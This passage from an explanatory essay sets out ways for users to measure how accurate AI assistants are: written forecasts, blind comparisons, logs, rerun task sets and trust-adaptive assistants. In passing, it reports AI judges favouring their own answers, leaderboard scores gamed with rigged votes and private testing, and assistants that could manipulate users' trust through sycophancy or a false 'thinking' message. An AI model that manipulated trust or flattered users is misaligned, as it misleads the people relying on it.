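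*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar mixture for organisations that use AI to do research. Auditors would have wide discretion over what to examine, but would choose a portion at random or by sampling from each part of the organisation, so they could follow trends.

### Writing down a judgement first

Before learning the outcome, users can write down how likely they think an AI's answer is to be right, then add the result when it arrives. Otherwise, their memory of how good the answer seemed can drift towards the outcome, and random checks don't prevent this. Outcomes can make ratings more accurate, and a written estimate lets users take them into account without losing their original judgement.

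The notes also show whether the user's confidence matches how often the answers are right. If they wrote "80%" beside 60 answers, about 48 of those should turn out to be right. Even with 60 answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this check also takes many answers. The case for keeping these notes rests mainly on research into hindsight, which didn't test whether the habit makes people better judges of an AI.

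There is better evidence about a related habit, recording one's own answer before seeing the AI's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one condition, participants saw the AI's answer alongside the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

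Participants who answered before seeing the AI's verdict could partly tell when to follow it. The published percentages imply that they switched to the AI's answer in 59% of disagreements when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% when the verdict was shown immediately, but the difference could be due to chance.

In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, participants had already made the same mistake, so the procedure showed them no advice and did not prompt them to look again. They shared the AI's error on 2.8% of all pairs, compared with 2.1% when they saw its verdict from the start. Recording an answer first helps when the user and the AI disagree, but finding the errors they share requires an independent check.

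### Hiding the model's name

People who believe they have a stronger model tend to rate its intelligence more highly, so a fair comparison should hide which model produced which answer. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how much labels can matter when there is no clear right answer. They asked 556 people to compare pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in English translation and one by GPT-4, and choose which better matched a given style. Participants chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. The labels distinguished a human from an AI, so labels that name two different models may have a smaller or larger effect.

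When GPT-5 was released in August 2025, many users protested that they preferred the older GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*, an anonymous developer then built a site that showed answers from both models without naming them. A slight majority of the users who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but these users may not be typical. The site also told both models to write short answers without formatting, because formatting would have revealed which model was which. This partly removed the warm, expansive style that some users liked in GPT-4o.

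The site offered tests of 5, 10 or 20 comparisons. In one out of 16 five-comparison tests, on average, a user with no preference would choose the same model every time. To be reasonably sure that a preference is real, a user needs to choose the same model at least nine times out of ten, or 15 times out of 20.

Answers can still contain clues to which model wrote them after the names are removed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models judged answers to 200 medical questions and favoured their own even with the names hidden. Showing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. Names had a much larger effect in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), where Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% as the labels varied. Users who have an AI judge answers therefore need to hide the names and avoid using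 a model to judge its own work.

Companies can also gain an advantage in blind tests. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, that gap would suggest that a model wins 64% of comparisons against one that is actually its equal. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes research showing that attackers can recognise a hidden model from its answers, and that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million can change the top rankings.

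Blinding also hides useful information. A model's reputation may be a good reason to expect more of it, but users should count that reputation once, as a prior, and not also let it raise their rating of each answer.

### Keeping a log

Logs help correct for distortions of memory, such as giving too much weight to an error because it came last or wrongly remembering the model's good idea as one's own. A useful entry records the date, the model and its settings, the task, who did which part, and whether the result was right. Developers in METR's study logged their working time accurately but misjudged how AI affected it, which suggests that a log is more reliable than an overall impression. However, a log can't show how long a task would have taken without AI.

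The most important entry in a user's log of AI outputs may be "not checked". If they record every output that caused no trouble as a success, the log will preserve the mistake of treating unchecked outputs as correct. If they have confirmed 40 of 100 outputs as right and 5 as wrong, and never checked the other 55, the AI's accuracy on the 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. They can estimate it at 40/45, or 89%, only if they chose the 45 at random. A separate entry for unclear results also prevents double updating, because the user no longer has to rely on a remembered interpretation.

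Logging takes little effort when software does it, but stored conversations may contain private or confidential material. A log can also omit the most important information, as Claude Code's saved sessions did when they stopped including the model's reasoning.

### Rerunning the same tasks

To tell a worse model from harder work, a user can save a set of tasks with known answers and run them again whenever they suspect a change. Even a perfect log can't show this difference. The test needs the same product and settings as the user's daily work, since the faults in Claude Code did not affect other companies' software that used the same models.

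The main difficulty is the number of tasks. The question in Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) is whether a higher score reflects a real difference or luck in the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, answers it by treating a test's questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ on separate samples, the number of tasks for each model is roughly

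n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there.

| Success rates to tell apart | Tasks for each model | Time to mark both sets, at two minutes a task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 60% | About 30 | 2 hours |
| 90% and 80% | About 200 | 13 hours |
| 90% and 85% | About 680 | 45 hours |

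Someone who wants to detect only a decline, and not a difference in either direction, needs about 540 tasks instead of 680.

Giving both models the same tasks can further reduce the number of tasks needed, because a task that both get right or both get wrong doesn't favour either. If the old model alone succeeds on 7.5% of tasks and the new one alone on 2.5%, again a 5-point difference, about 310 tasks run on both models would be enough. Running each task several times also helps, because a model's answers vary between runs.

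A set of 30 tasks is still useful because it will usually reveal a collapse in a model's performance, though it can't show whether performance has declined slightly. It also becomes less informative if the user's work changes or the tasks end up in a model's training data.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Few users have 45 hours for marking, so it would be simpler if developers published accuracy figures. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested how much such figures help. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information people receive, here an AI's recommendations.) In each of 160 rounds, 377 participants looked at a photograph of a face and stated how likely the person was to be over 21. They then saw the AI's opinion, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate.

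The AI was right 76.3% of the time. About half of the participants were told that it was about 76% accurate, and that this was better than most people but worse than the best. In every round, they also saw that it recognised about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. The other participants were told nothing about its accuracy.

At the end, everyone estimated how often the AI had been right. These estimates were off by an average of 13.8 percentage points among those who had seen the figures and 18.4 among those who hadn't. The two groups' average estimates were similar (68.2% and 67.0%), so seeing the figures must have helped mainly by reducing large overestimates and underestimates.

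Both groups used the advice to revise their figures in much the same way, and their final accuracy did not reliably differ. Participants left their figure unchanged in 78.6% of all rounds. The advice raised their accuracy from 61.8% to 66.2%, but they could have reached 76.3% by following the AI every time.

Participants adjusted their estimates by less than the AI's accuracy justified. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 45% chance that someone is over 21, and the AI says "over". If its errors are independent of the participant's, this opinion is 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8, times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under. The participant's estimate should rise to about 69%, but people who started between 40% and 50% rose by only about eight points on average. Those who started at 65% should have reached 84%, but people who already leaned that far towards the AI's opinion hardly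 moved. The calculation may overstate how far participants should have moved, because a face that misleads a person may also mislead the AI, but this is unlikely to explain why they hardly responded when the AI agreed with them.

Correcting people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy is therefore not enough to correct their behaviour, because they may still not know how to use that information. Under the same assumption, someone facing a 76% accurate adviser should side with it in any disagreement unless they are more than about 76% sure of their own answer, but people can know the published figure without knowing this rule. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also learned that an AI was about 76% accurate. Their own accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw its answers, and explanations made them more confident without making them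 more accurate.

People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy still affect how much they rely on it. Biswas and colleagues found that belief in the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether people let it answer for them. In an earlier experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants followed an AI more when told it was highly accurate and less when told it was not, although its real accuracy never changed. Lu and Yin's participants also adjusted their reliance to the accuracy figure they saw. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, the average belief moved by only about one point, so average reliance was unlikely to change much. Published figures probably affect behaviour most when they contradict what people expected. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that people adjust to information about accuracy, but imperfectly.

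### Assistants that respond to trust

If users don't act on accurate figures, an assistant could try to influence each decision directly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested assistants that behave differently when a user's trust is very low or very high. People with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Afterwards, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

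Without any adjustment, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

| When the assistant stepped in | What it did | Result at those moments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust below 5 | Gave reasons for its answer | Under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) fell by 13% to 31% |
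| Trust above 8 | Gave reasons why it might be wrong | Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) fell by 10% to 23% |
| Trust above 8 | Made the user wait ten seconds before deciding | Over-reliance fell |
| Trust below 5 | Showed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds | No clear benefit |

Explanations were less useful when they appeared every time, and supporting ones made the doctors less accurate. The adjustments also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions, reducing under-reliance at low trust from 65% to 44% and over-reliance at high trust from 56% to 42%.

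These results are encouraging, but each condition had only 20 or 30 people. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering when a supporting explanation appeared, so some of the benefit may have come from the delay. The comparisons also cover only moments of low or high trust, and the assistant's behaviour could have affected who reached those moments. More broadly, Raees and Papangelis found mixed results for attempts to improve reliance and for other influences on it, with seven positive, five negative and six showing no clear effect. The participants were novices in 20 of their 22 studies, and few studies followed how reliance develops over time.

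The method also requires knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Participants reported this after every problem, which few real users would tolerate. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session, their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust participants reported. Participants also always learned the correct answer, and mistaken trust is hard to correct without that feedback.

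A more serious objection to a system that manages its users' trust is that its developer usually earns more when people use it more. Giving users reasons to accept its answers serves that interest, while counter-arguments and pauses slow people down and may drive them away. A company could therefore include the reasons to accept and quietly leave out the counter-arguments and pauses. VentureBeat quotes the anthropologist Webb Keane, who calls sycophancy a "deceptive design choice that manipulates users for profit", and tracking users' trust would give a company better information for such manipulation. Even in the experiment, the "thinking" message was untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning.

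Commercial interests don't always favour more trust. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to doctors may worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable for the resulting harm. They also say they don't condone using the method to manipulate people, and they recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

Disclosure would not fully solve the problem, because the assistant responds to how much the user trusts it, not to whether that trust is accurate. Someone who rates their trust in an AI at 4 out of 10 on a subject where it is right 40% of the time has judged it well, but the assistant would still argue for its answers. An independent record of accuracy on the user's own kind of task would give both the user and the assistant a better target for trust. The user could also control the assistant's adjustments, or an outside auditor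 could test whether they reduce errors from both too much and too little trust.

### When the results come too late or not at all

Most of these methods assume that someone can eventually mark an answer right or wrong, which nobody can do for a literary style or a business strategy. Users can still check details such as whether the sources exist and the arithmetic is correct, but an AI that gets these right may give poor strategic advice. Blind comparisons can show which model people prefer, but not whether they prefer it because it flatters them.

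Other answers can be clearly judged only years later. Written forecasts are most valuable for these answers, because people have the most time to misremember what they expected. But the results may provide less information than their number suggests. For example, one stock-market crash can make 20 pieces of investment advice fail together. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.5, 20 outcomes provide about as much information as two independent ones.

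A model will probably be withdrawn before a user who checks a few outputs a week can estimate its accuracy well. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Pro, Willison noted that its predecessor, GPT-5 Pro, was three months old and would remain available for another 90 days. A user who checked five random outputs a week over those six months would have about 130 results, slightly fewer than the 138 needed to estimate an accuracy of 90% to within 5 points.

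Results from an old model are still some evidence about a new one, but the user should give them less weight. Suppose the old model was right in 124 of 138 checks, and the user counts that record as only 20 answers, or Beta(18, 2). If the new model gets 24 of its first 30 checks right, the user should estimate its accuracy at 42/50, or 84%. With the old record at full weight, the estimate would be 88%. No formula gives the right discount, because it depends on how much the model has changed. A user who keeps a saved set of tasks can avoid most of the wait for new results by running the whole set on the day the new model arrives.
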